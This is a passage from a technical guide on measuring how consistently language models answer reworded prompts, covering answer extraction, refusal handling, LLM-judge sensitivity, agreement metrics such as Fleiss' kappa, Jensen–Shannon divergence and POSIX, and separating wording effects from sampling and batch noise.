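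Looser rules also cause errors. The code for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options, first searches for "answer is" followed by a letter. If it finds nothing, it can use the last stand-alone capital letter from A to J, according to *ABCD* (2026). Under that rule, "I cannot answer this" is scored as option I. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so there is more text to misread. In an example from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), one rule took an answer from the middle of the model's thinking, and another mistook the C in a unit of measurement for option C.

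Requiring a strict format makes answers easier to extract but can interfere with the model's reasoning, as Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They also found systematic errors in LLM-based extraction. A small model trained to extract answers can do very well, at least on familiar styles of response. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues labelled about 2,000 responses by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. It identified the chosen option with 99% accuracy, compared with 55% for string matching.

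### Refusals and other invalid answers

Some responses, such as refusals, contain no valid choice. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in one wording, but in a second wording it refuses 40 and answers the other 60 as before. Dropping the refusals gives a consistency of 100%, although the rewording stopped the model from answering 40 questions. Counting refusal as its own category gives 60%. Replacing each refusal with a random letter, as some benchmarks do with missing answers, would give about 70% on four-option questions, because about ten of the random letters would match by chance.

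Forced choice hides refusals. When Wang, Ma and colleagues let Llama-2-7B-Chat write its answers, it refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, but the letter probabilities still yielded an answer each time. The model also refused up to about half of the opinion questions, which probably helps explain why its written answers varied so little when the options were reordered. A model that refuses every variant of a prompt is perfectly consistent, so the share of matching refusals should be reported with the consistency score.

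It helps to label each kind of invalid answer separately. Wang, Hu and colleagues use separate labels for "no correct answer", "refusal" and "I do not know". Unreadable output needs a fourth label, because the parser or a length limit may have caused it. These labels give written answers more ways to differ than forced choice allows, which can make them look slightly less consistent. Mistral-7B's higher entropy in *Look at the Text* came partly from the extra labels.

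### The judge's own sensitivity to wording

An LLM judge is usually a preference-trained model with a prompt of its own. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) made this point in *JudgeSense*, in reply to Hua and colleagues, and tested 25 judges on 880 items. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judges sometimes disagreed with themselves even on identical prompts. Rewording lowered agreement by a further 6 percentage points or so when they judged factual accuracy, and by about 18 points when they rated a summary's coherence on a five-point scale. Reducing the coherence ratings to "high" or "low" removed about 59% of the loss on that task.

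Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tested five judge models on twelve datasets, using five wordings of each judge prompt. When a judge received the same prompt five times, its verdicts agreed with a Fleiss' kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.89. Across wordings, kappa fell to between 0.24 and 0.40, depending on which of the paper's averages is used. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

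The wordings were not perfectly equivalent. For example, "clear and easy to comprehend" is a stricter standard for a response than "understandable". Annotators rated the pairs 76 out of 100 on whether they called for the same evaluation. But the human agreement of 0.80 suggests that differences in meaning explain only part of the drop.

When judges compared a response with a known correct answer and scored it from 1 to 5, their average kappa was 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o ranked from first to third among four models, depending on how the judge's instructions were worded. These figures probably overstate the problem for simple extraction, because deciding whether a response names a particular answer, such as Khartoum, is easier than rating its correctness out of five.

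As with faulty paraphrases, though, even rare mistakes add up. A judge that misreads 2% of responses at random will report a change on about 22% of the questions that a model answered alike in all 12 variants ($1-0.98^{12}\approx0.22$). Several precautions help:

- Ask the judge to name the chosen option or answer, not to rate the response.
- Show it the original question every time, so that the variant's wording cannot affect its reading.
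- Fix the judge model and its prompt before the test, since changing the judge is a further source of variance.
- Repeat the scoring with two or three other wordings of the judge prompt, and report how much the consistency score changes.

Subasic and colleagues recommend combining the judge's verdicts across wordings. Their best method accepts a verdict only when more than half of the wordings produce it, and it raised the correlation with human scores on all three datasets. Part of the gain may come from leaving out the hard cases, because the advantage shrank when they filled those in with averages. In a consistency test, a person should score any response on which the judge's verdicts differ between wordings, and that response should stay in the results.

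### Choosing a main score and a second one

The main score should read answers in the way that their eventual user will. The second should have a different weakness.

| Purpose of the test | Main score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether people get the same answer | LLM judge that names the answer | Rule-based parsing of the same text |
| Find out whether software can rely on the output | The software's own parser | LLM judge on the same text |
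| Compare a tuned model with its base model | Forced choice in an identical format | LLM judge on both models' written answers |

The rule-based and forced-choice scores should cover the same questions and variants, and each should appear with the share of invalid answers for every variant. If the two scores differ noticeably, someone should read a random sample of the responses on which they disagree, without knowing which variant produced each one. A flip that appears only under rule-based parsing should be treated as a change of format unless that reading shows otherwise. If a flip appears only under forced choice, the option probabilities have changed, but the written answer may not.

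## Turning answers into a measure of inconsistency

Scoring turns the responses into a table with a row for each question and a column for each wording. In the invented example below, a model chooses between options A and B on five questions, each asked in four wordings.

| Question | Correct answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | 6 of 6 |
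| 2 | A | A | A | A | B | 3 of 6 |
| 3 | B | B | B | B | B | 6 of 6 |
| 4 | A | A | A | B | B | 2 of 6 |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | A | 6 of 6 |
| Accuracy | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | |

Common measures put this model's consistency anywhere from 0.49 to 0.85, although they all use the same twenty answers.

### Counting matching answers

The simplest measure is the all-alike share, the fraction of questions that get the same answer in every wording. Here it is 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Faghih and colleagues report the remainder, the share of questions with conflicting results, and call it the non-determinism rate, even though their models answered without randomness.

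The all-alike share treats AAAB and AABB as equally inconsistent. It also tends to fall as testers add variants, because a single different answer fails the question. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to 95% of the possible wordings of a two-option question, and the exceptions are random. All its answers will match about 91% of the time with two wordings, 81% with four and 60% with ten, even though the model is the same. All-alike shares are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of variants.

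Pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem. For question $i$ it is

$$P_i=\frac{1}{V(V-1)}\sum_{c} n_{ic}\,(n_{ic}-1)$$

where $V$ is the number of wordings and $n_{ic}$ is the number of them that got answer $c$. Question 2 has three A's and one B, so $P_2=(3\cdot2+1\cdot0)/(4\cdot3)=0.5$. The mean over the five questions is 0.767, which is the chance that two different wordings of a randomly chosen question get the same answer. In the 95% example its expected value is about 91% for any number of wordings. With only two wordings, one minus pairwise agreement is the flip rate.

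Some researchers use the majority share instead. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) defines it as $\max_c n_{ic}/V_i$, the fraction of valid answers that match the most common one, where $V_i$ is the number of variants with a valid answer. The average for the five questions above is 0.85. The majority share ignores how the other answers are divided, so AABB and AABC both score 0.5, although their pairwise agreement is 0.33 and 0.17. Its lowest possible value also depends on the number of options. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tests five prompt styles and gives 0.2 as the score for maximum inconsistency, which is possible on a four-option question only if an invalid response counts as a fifth answer. Otherwise, at least two of the five answers must match, and the minimum is 0.4.

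### Correcting for chance

A model that says "yes" to almost everything will agree with itself across wordings whether or not it reads the questions. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the model's overall mix of answers would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\sum_c p_c^2$$

Here $\bar P$ is the mean pairwise agreement and $p_c$ is the share of all answers that are $c$. In the example, 13 of the 20 answers are A, so $P_e=0.65^2+0.35^2=0.545$ and $\kappa=(0.767-0.545)/(1-0.545)=0.487$.

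Kappa can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings. It says "yes" to both wordings of 95 questions and changes its answer on the other five. Pairwise agreement is 0.95, but 97.5% of all answers are "yes", so chance agreement is 0.951 and kappa is about −0.03. If the 95 stable questions were split about evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa would be about 0.90 with the same number of changed answers.

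*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) avoids kappa for this reason and reports plain pairwise agreement. Kappa is still useful for checking whether the answers depend on the questions. The medical model that learned to say "Yes" to every question would have perfect pairwise agreement, but its kappa would be undefined because the numerator and denominator are both zero.

The same answers can seem more or less consistent depending on the measure. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each moral dilemma in 14 languages. Pairwise agreement was 81%, but the average kappa was 0.56, which is only "moderate" by a common convention. They also report that 75.9% of dilemmas had consistent answers, counting a dilemma as consistent if the answers to at least four of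 the five paraphrases agreed. The share with the same answer to all five cannot be higher and is probably lower.

For yes-or-no questions in two wordings, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, also consider the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of answers:

$$\phi=\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}-p_{10}\,p_{01}}{\sqrt{p_{1\cdot}\;p_{0\cdot}\;p_{\cdot1}\;p_{\cdot0}}}$$

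Here $p_{10}$ is the share of questions answered "yes" in the first wording and "no" in the second, and the other terms in the numerator follow the same pattern. A dot stands for either answer, so $p_{1\cdot}$ is the share of "yes" answers in the first wording. Phi is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if the two sets of answers are unrelated, and negative if rewording tends to reverse the answer. Mutual information, another measure they examine, is how much one set reveals about the other, so it is as high for perfect reversal as for perfect agreement. If the model always says "yes", phi is undefined and mutual information is zero, so a model gets no credit for a constant answer under either measure.

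### Comparing accuracy

When there is an answer key, testers often compare the model's accuracy across wordings. The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, here $1.0-0.6=0.4$. The standard deviation uses every wording:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(A_v-\bar A)^2}$$

where $A_v$ is accuracy under wording $v$ and $\bar A$ is the average, here 0.85. That gives 0.19, or 0.17 if the sum is divided by $V$ instead of $V-1$, so papers should state which version they use. The spread depends on only two wordings, and it tends to grow as testers add more. If accuracies followed a bell curve, the expected spread would be about 2.1 standard deviations with four wordings and 3.3 with twelve.

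Both measures miss flips that cancel out. If only the answers to question 2 change, from AAAB to BBAA, the model gets question 2 wrong under wordings 1 and 2 and question 4 wrong under wordings 3 and 4, so its accuracy is 0.8 under every wording.

| Measure | Original table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by wording | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Spread of accuracy | 0.40 | 0 |
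| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.19 | 0 |
| All-alike share | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean pairwise agreement | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.487 | 0.444 |

The spread and standard deviation now make the model look perfectly stable, although two of the five questions still get different answers and pairwise agreement is slightly worse. Faghih and colleagues' TruthfulQA results for Qwen-3 1.7B are a real example of this.

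Measuring correctness separately for each question avoids the cancellation. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, define PromptSensiScore as the average difference in score between two wordings of the same question:

$$\mathrm{PSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2}{V(V-1)}\sum_{u<v}|Y_{iu}-Y_{iv}|$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $Y_{iv}$ is the score for question $i$ under wording $v$. The score can be 0 or 1 for a wrong or right answer, or a quality rating in between, so PSS also works for written responses that a judge grades. In the original table PSS is 0.233, and in the altered one it rises to 0.267. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a score below 0.1 as robust, though they add that some tasks need more stability than others.

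XParaCon, which Choi introduced with RoParQ, also works question by question:

$$\mathrm{XParaCon}=-\log_2\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}_i\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{SD}_i$ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy on question $i$ across three wordings, and each accuracy is an average over eight orders of the answer options. The minus sign makes higher scores better, and a score one point higher means half the average standard deviation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 3.43 on general knowledge and 5.16 on mathematics correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.03. With one option order and four wordings, the original table above would score 2.42 and the altered one 2.32 (dividing by $V$).

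PSS and XParaCon miss a change from one wrong answer to another, as does a judge that only marks answers right or wrong. They also count a question that the model always gets wrong as perfectly stable, which can make weak models look good. This and Choi's selection of questions may help explain why Mistral-7B-Instruct, with only 34% accuracy on mathematics, had a higher XParaCon there than the more accurate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. XParaCon also has no upper limit, since a model with no variation would score infinity.

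### Worst case and average

Average accuracy estimates how often someone who picks a wording at random will get a correct answer. A safety test may instead need to measure the share of questions the model gets right in every wording. Faghih and colleagues call this share reliable capability, and they call the share it gets right in at least one wording maximum capability. In the original table, average accuracy is 0.85, reliable capability is 0.60 and maximum capability is 1.0.

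Like the all-alike share, reliable capability can only fall or stay the same as testers add wordings to a fixed set of questions, while maximum capability can only rise or stay the same. Faghih and colleagues treat the maximum as an approximate upper bound on what the model knows, but lucky guesses can inflate it. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question has about a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. Faghih and colleagues used open questions, where lucky guesses should be rarer.

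Accuracy under the worst single wording is another measure. In the original table it happens to equal reliable capability, at 0.60. In the altered table it rises to 0.80 while reliable capability stays at 0.60, because different questions fail under different wordings. Worst-wording accuracy therefore suits a developer who must send every question in one format and doesn't know which, but not one who wants to know which questions the model answers correctly under every wording.

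A developer who can choose the wording may care only about a model's score with the best one. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, found that using this score instead of the average can change which models look strongest. On LMENTRY's language tasks, models built on LLaMA were comparable to those built on T5 under the best instructions but fell behind on average, because they did poorly with many of the paraphrases. Developers should choose the best wording on one set of questions and test it on another, since with hundreds of paraphrases some will score well by luck.

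If the purpose is to rank models, the question is whether the order survives rewording. Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's $W$:

$$W=\frac{12\sum_{j=1}^{n}(R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $m$ wordings each rank $n$ models, $R_j$ is the sum of model $j$'s ranks and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. $W$ is 1 if every wording gives the same order. On the ten LMENTRY tasks it ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. With many wordings, $W$ is close to the average rank correlation that Hua and colleagues report. Neither measure takes account of how far apart the models are, so a change of half a point can reorder two nearly equal models.

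### Measuring changes in probability

A model's probabilities can change without changing its answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities directly:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the option probabilities under two wordings, $M$ is their average, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}$. With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence alone would depend on which wording came first and could be infinite.

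| Probability of "yes" in two wordings | Does the answer flip? | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | Yes | 0.714 |

The two wordings with the smallest divergence in the table still produce different answers. Their divergence is about a hundred times smaller than the one in the last row, although the most probable answer flips in the same way in both. A model that is unsure about everything can therefore have a low divergence and still flip often, which matters when comparing models that differ in confidence. But Yang and colleagues found that divergences calculated for each question were much better than flip rates at detecting the effect of an edit, because divergences are sensitive to small shifts.

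For more than two wordings, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, first find the centroid $C^*$, the distribution with the smallest total divergence from all the others. They then average each wording's divergence from it:

$$C^*=\arg\min_{Q}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\mathrm{JSD}(Q,P_v),\qquad D=\frac1V\sum_{v=1}^{V}\mathrm{JSD}(C^*,P_v)$$

If the model answers "yes" with certainty to half the wordings and "no" with certainty to the other half, the centroid is 50–50. The formula gives 0.31 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.22 with natural ones. Moore and colleagues state a maximum of about 0.46 for two options, which is the square root of 0.22, so they probably used the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same logarithm and all report the divergence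 or all report the distance.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, measure sensitivity in classification tasks by averaging the class probabilities over all wordings and taking the entropy of the result:

$$S_i=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar p_i(c)\ln \bar p_i(c)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar p_i(c)$ is the average probability of class $c$ for item $i$. A score of 0 means that every wording gives the same class with certainty, and 1 means that the average is spread evenly over all classes. Averaging first loses some information. A model that is torn 50–50 under every wording gets a sensitivity of 1, and so does a model that switches from a certain A to a certain B. Errica and colleagues turned off random sampling, which should make most of their measured sensitivity come from real changes between wordings.

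Their second metric is called consistency, but it compares different items that belong to the same class:

$$C(i,j)=1-\tfrac12\sum_{c=1}^{K}|\bar p_i(c)-\bar p_j(c)|$$

Consistency can show whether rewording causes the same mistakes across a class. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a seven-class set of scientific texts, sensitivity was only 0.043, but consistency was 0.479. Rewording rarely changed the model's answers there, so most of the disagreement between items of the same class must come from the items themselves, and better instructions would probably not fix it.

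### POSIX

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, apply the same idea to whole written responses. For one question with wordings $x_1,\dots,x_V$, and the response $y_v$ that the model wrote to each, their index is

$$\psi=\frac{1}{V(V-1)}\sum_{u=1}^{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{1}{L_v}\left|\log\frac{P(y_v\mid x_u)}{P(y_v\mid x_v)}\right|$$

The terms work as follows:

- $P(y_v\mid x_v)$ is the probability of the response under the wording that produced it.
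- $P(y_v\mid x_u)$ is the probability of the same response under another wording.
- The logarithm of their ratio is zero if the wording makes no difference, and the absolute value makes a rise count as much as a fall.
- $L_v$ is the length of the response in tokens, so that long responses don't get high scores merely for being long.
- $V(V-1)$ is the number of ordered pairs of different wordings. Terms with $u=v$ are zero.

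POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all questions. Suppose a model answers "Khartoum" to one wording of the Nile question and "Cairo" to another, and each answer is two tokens long.

| Response | Probability under wording 1 | Probability under wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Khartoum", written for wording 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "Cairo", written for wording 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

With natural logarithms, "Khartoum" contributes $\tfrac12|\ln(0.10/0.80)|=1.04$ and "Cairo" contributes $\tfrac12|\ln(0.15/0.60)|=0.69$. Dividing the sum by $2\cdot1$ gives $\psi=0.87$.

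Now suppose the model writes "Khartoum" both times, with probability 0.90 under wording 1 and 0.45 under wording 2. Each response contributes $\tfrac12\ln 2=0.35$, so $\psi=0.35$ even though the written answers are identical. Chatterjee and colleagues count this change in probability as sensitivity. A user who always gets the most probable answer would see no difference, but if the model samples its answers at random, the second wording produces "Khartoum" only half as often.

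POSIX has no fixed maximum and, like forced choice, needs access to the model's probabilities. It can give a high score when two responses have the same meaning but use different words. Because it divides by length, it can also give a low score when the meaning changes. If changing one word reverses the conclusion of a 100-token explanation, the difference is averaged over all 100 tokens and barely raises the score.

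### Comparing open-ended text

For free text, exact matching is too strict. "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" would count as a complete disagreement, as Raj and colleagues point out. Their general solution is to keep pairwise agreement but replace the test for identical answers with a function $f$ that scores how well two texts agree:

$$\mathrm{Cons}=\frac{1}{V(V-1)}\sum_{u\neq v} f(y_u,y_v)$$

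The result depends heavily on $f$. In 2022, Raj and colleagues had three volunteers label 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent, then compared several choices of $f$ with these labels.

| Agreement function | Rank correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|
| Entailment (does one answer imply the other?) | 0.70 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.52 |
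| Word overlap | 0.32 |
| Overlap of names | 0.15 |

Similarity scores have trouble with answers that are worded alike but contradict each other, such as "They meet at Khartoum" and "They meet at Cairo". BERTScore also hardly separated the models, ranging from about 86 to 92 out of 100 across all models and settings, while entailment ranged from about 4 to 43. The correlations come from the answers of one small base model, OPT-2.7B, so entailment may do better or worse on the long, careful answers of a modern chat model.

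*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example in which a similarity score does not separate form from substance. A model diagnosed a patient with chronic lung disease, and its answer to the original prompt had a BERTScore of 0.97. When the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the model gave the same diagnosis in the wrong format, and the score fell to 0.75. When the sentence structure was changed, the model gave a wrong diagnosis, and the score was 0.67. The answer with only a format error therefore scored 0.22 below the original, while the one with the wrong diagnosis scored just 0.08 lower still. This is only one case, but it would be hard to set a threshold for "similar enough" from such scores.

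As with paraphrased questions, two answers should count as equivalent only if each entails the other. "They meet at Khartoum, in Sudan" entails "They meet in Sudan", but the second doesn't entail the first.

Another option is to sort the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, as Raj and colleagues did in their later work:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{k}\frac{|G_k|}{V}\log_2\frac{|G_k|}{V}$$

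where $|G_k|$ is the number of answers in group $k$. Four answers that all name Khartoum have an entropy of 0, three for Khartoum and one for Cairo have 0.81, and an even split has 1. As with an LLM judge, a person should check a sample of the model's decisions about which answers match, including some pairs that differ only in a name, a number or a "not".

### Matching the measure to the purpose

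| Purpose | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often rewording changes an answer | Mean pairwise agreement | Number of variants and share of invalid answers |
| Find questions that are safe under every tested wording | Share answered correctly in all variants | All-alike share and number of variants |
| Check that answers depend on the questions | Fleiss' kappa | Pairwise agreement and the overall mix of answers |
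| Show how far a benchmark score could move | Standard deviation of accuracy | Lowest and highest accuracy, and pairwise agreement |
| Choose a prompt for a product | Accuracy of the best wording on new questions | Average accuracy over all wordings |
| Detect small effects on multiple-choice answers | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Flip rate |
| Detect changes in the probability of written responses | POSIX | Agreement in meaning between the responses |
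| Compare the meaning of written answers | Entailment in both directions | Agreement with human judgments on a sample |

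## Separating the effect of wording from random variation

Suppose a model picks option A over option B with probability 0.7, whatever the wording. A tester who runs two wordings once each will still get different answers 42% of the time ($0.7\cdot0.3+0.3\cdot0.7$), the same rate as running one prompt twice. These differences are sampling noise, and a flip rate or pairwise agreement score counts them as inconsistency unless the tester subtracts this noise.

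### Subtracting the model's disagreement with itself

The correction requires at least two runs of each wording. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of answer A under two wordings. Two answers to different wordings disagree with probability

$$D_{\text{between}}=p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)=p_1+p_2-2p_1p_2$$

Two answers to the same wording disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ for wording 1 and $2p_2(1-p_2)$ for wording 2. The mean of these is

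$$D_{\text{within}}=p_1+p_2-p_1^2-p_2^2$$

Subtracting leaves only the effect of wording:

$$D_{\text{between}}-D_{\text{within}}=p_1^2+p_2^2-2p_1p_2=(p_1-p_2)^2$$

| $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Disagreement between wordings | Mean disagreement within a wording | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

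The excess is the square of the shift in probability, so a shift of 10 percentage points adds only one percentage point of disagreement. The square root of the excess gives the size of the shift, so an excess of 0.16 means a shift of 0.4. With more than two options, the excess is $\tfrac12\sum_c(p_{1c}-p_{2c})^2$, where $c$ runs over the options.

With only a few runs, the estimate for a single question will sometimes be negative by chance. Testers should keep the negative values when they average over questions. Replacing them with zero would make a model look sensitive to wording even if it isn't.

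Subtracting random variation can change which model looks more sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each judge model every item four times, twice in each of two wordings. When rating the coherence of summaries, Llama-3 8B gave the same rating across wordings 67% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 62%. On identical prompts, Llama repeated its rating every time, but DeepSeek did so only 67% of the time. Rewording therefore lowered Llama's agreement by 33 points and DeepSeek's by about 5 points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

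DeepSeek's small loss does not prove that it is unaffected by wording, because noise can also hide an effect. If rewording completely reversed a model's answer, as in the last row of the table, replacing half of its answers with coin tosses would change the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 and reduce the excess from 1.00 to 0.25. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, a wrong setting lowered one judge's agreement with itself to 0.864, which was enough to hide the whole effect of rewording.

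They no longer interpret results for a judge whose agreement with itself is below 0.90. This rule can bias the average, since it selects judges using one of the two numbers in the subtraction. Without the rule, the average loss on coherence is 15.8 points instead of about 18, and they report both. The uncorrected agreement is also worth reporting, because someone who gets a different answer on the second try is no better off if chance caused it.

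### Why temperature zero does not remove the problem

Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Many testers use this setting and run each prompt once because they assume no random variation remains.

The output can still vary. Computers round off when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, fast software for language models chooses that order based on batch size, the number of requests it processes together. These small differences can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and in four different batches. Three batches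 reproduced the original output exactly, and the fourth first differed from it at token 58.

Researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that answers usually vary because of changes in batch size. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), they argue that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins. The software developer Simon Willison quotes their conclusion that batch sizes change because server load changes.

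Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much accuracy varies with hardware and batch size. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in the common 16-bit number format BF16 and zero in the more precise 32-bit format. The standard deviation in BF16 was much smaller for models that don't write out long reasoning, at just under 2 points on the same problems and about 1 point on a larger mathematics set. A tester who keeps the hardware and batch size fixed should see less variation, but users of a commercial service usually can't fix either.

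Greedy decoding also exaggerates small changes in probability. Suppose rewording lowers the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.49. At temperature zero, the answer flips every time and repeat runs of each wording agree perfectly, so subtracting the disagreement between repeat runs leaves an excess of 1, all attributed to wording. With random sampling, the excess would be 0.0004. Both figures are correct for their own setting. Users of a product that runs at temperature zero will get different answers, but the flip is poor evidence that the model understands the two wordings differently, because almost any edit could have caused it.

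Testers should use the temperature at which people will use the model, and repeat the runs even if that temperature is zero. Sending all the wordings and repeats in shuffled order also helps, because otherwise a busy server or an unannounced model update might affect only one wording.

### Splitting the variance into parts

For a full table of questions, wordings and runs, testers can divide the variance of the scores into parts. If $Y_{ivr}$ is the score on question $i$ with wording $v$ in run $r$, then

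$$Y_{ivr}=\mu+\alpha_i+\phi_v+(\alpha\phi)_{iv}+\rho_{ivr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and the other terms are departures from it:

- **Question**, $\alpha_i$: some questions are harder than others.
- **Wording**, $\phi_v$: a wording raises or lowers accuracy across the board.
- **Question-by-wording**, $(\alpha\phi)_{iv}$: a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others.
- **Repeat-run**, $\rho_{ivr}$: the same prompt gets a different score when it runs again.

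In the five-question table used earlier to compare measures, 17 of the 20 answers were correct, so the total variance is $0.85\cdot0.15=0.1275$. The question part is 0.04, the variance of the five questions' accuracies (1, 0.75, 1, 0.5 and 1). The remaining 0.0875, or 69% of the total, is variation within questions. Of this, 0.0275 comes from wording, and is the variance of the four wordings' accuracies (1, 1, 0.8 and 0.6). The other 0.06 is the question-by-wording and repeat-run parts combined.

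Each wording ran only once, so the table can't separate the effect of wording from random variation within the 0.06, and the 0.0275 also contains some noise. We therefore can't conclude that wording causes 69% of the variance. A model that answers question 4 correctly half the time under every wording could easily have produced that row. Running each prompt ten times would show whether wording or noise explains it. If the model always answers question 4 correctly under wordings 1 and 2 and always incorrectly under wordings 3 and 4, wording is responsible. If it answers correctly about five times in ten under all four, the variation is noise.

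Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, ran their prompts often enough to separate the effect of wording from random variation. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. An automatic scorer rated the ideas for originality, and a program counted them.

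| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeat runs of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The rest comes from models reacting differently to the same prompt. For the number of ideas, repeat runs varied eight times as much as prompts did, so comparing two prompts with one run each would mostly have measured noise. The 36.4% for originality does not show how sensitive models are to equivalent prompts, because only four of the ten prompts were minor variations, such as a new phrasing or added spelling errors. Others included a worked example or told the model to adopt a highly creative persona, which was meant to change the answers.

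For some purposes, it is useful to compare this variation with the differences that a test is meant to detect. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across repeat runs to the standard deviation across 30 system prompts, and divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so a single answer there was weak evidence of how the model differed from the others.

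These ratios are probably somewhat too high in many cases. Nguyen and Ahmad add the standard deviations together, which they describe as a conservative upper bound. Standard deviations of independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller. GPT-4o also appears to have run at its default temperature with one answer per system prompt, so its wording term already included noise that the ratio counted again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the opposite problem, because the calculation set its noise to zero when the random seed could not be varied.

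### Projecting the error of a planned test

Once the parts are known, they show how a tester should divide a limited number of runs between questions, wordings and repeats. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls this approach "total evaluation error". It extends the model above to several temperatures $h$ and several models $m$, which can be either the models under test or the judges that score them:

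$$Y_{ivhm}^{(r)}=\mu+\alpha_i+\phi_v+\lambda_m+\tau_h+(\phi\lambda)_{vm}+(\alpha\lambda)_{im}+(\phi\tau)_{vh}+(\alpha\tau)_{ih}+(\alpha\phi)_{iv}+\epsilon_{ivhm}+\rho_{ivhm}^{(r)}$$

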